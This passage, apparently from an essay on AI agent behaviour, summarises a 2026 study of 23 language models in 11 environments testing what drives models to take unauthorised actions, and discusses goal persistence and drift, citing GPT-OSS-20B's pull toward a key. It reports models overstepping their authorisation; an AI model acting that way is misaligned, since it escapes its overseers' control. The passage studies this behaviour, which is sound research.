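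In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) made systematic changes of this kind for 23 language models in 11 test environments, to see what makes models do things that nobody has authorised. They varied twelve features of the environments, six strategic and six not. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well, though the strategic features should presumably have mattered much more if the models broke rules only to achieve their goals. The strategic features also had no more influence in more capable models. However, there was some evidence that models are becoming more sensitive to conflicts between goals.

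Whether a prompted goal belongs to the model therefore depends partly on how firmly the model keeps it when the rest of its surroundings change. A profit goal belongs more clearly to an agent that still pursues it after reading a hundred pages of another agent's goal drift than to one that takes up whatever the last few pages were about. By the same test, GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to the key would be its own if it persisted after the prompt stopped mentioning what keys are for.
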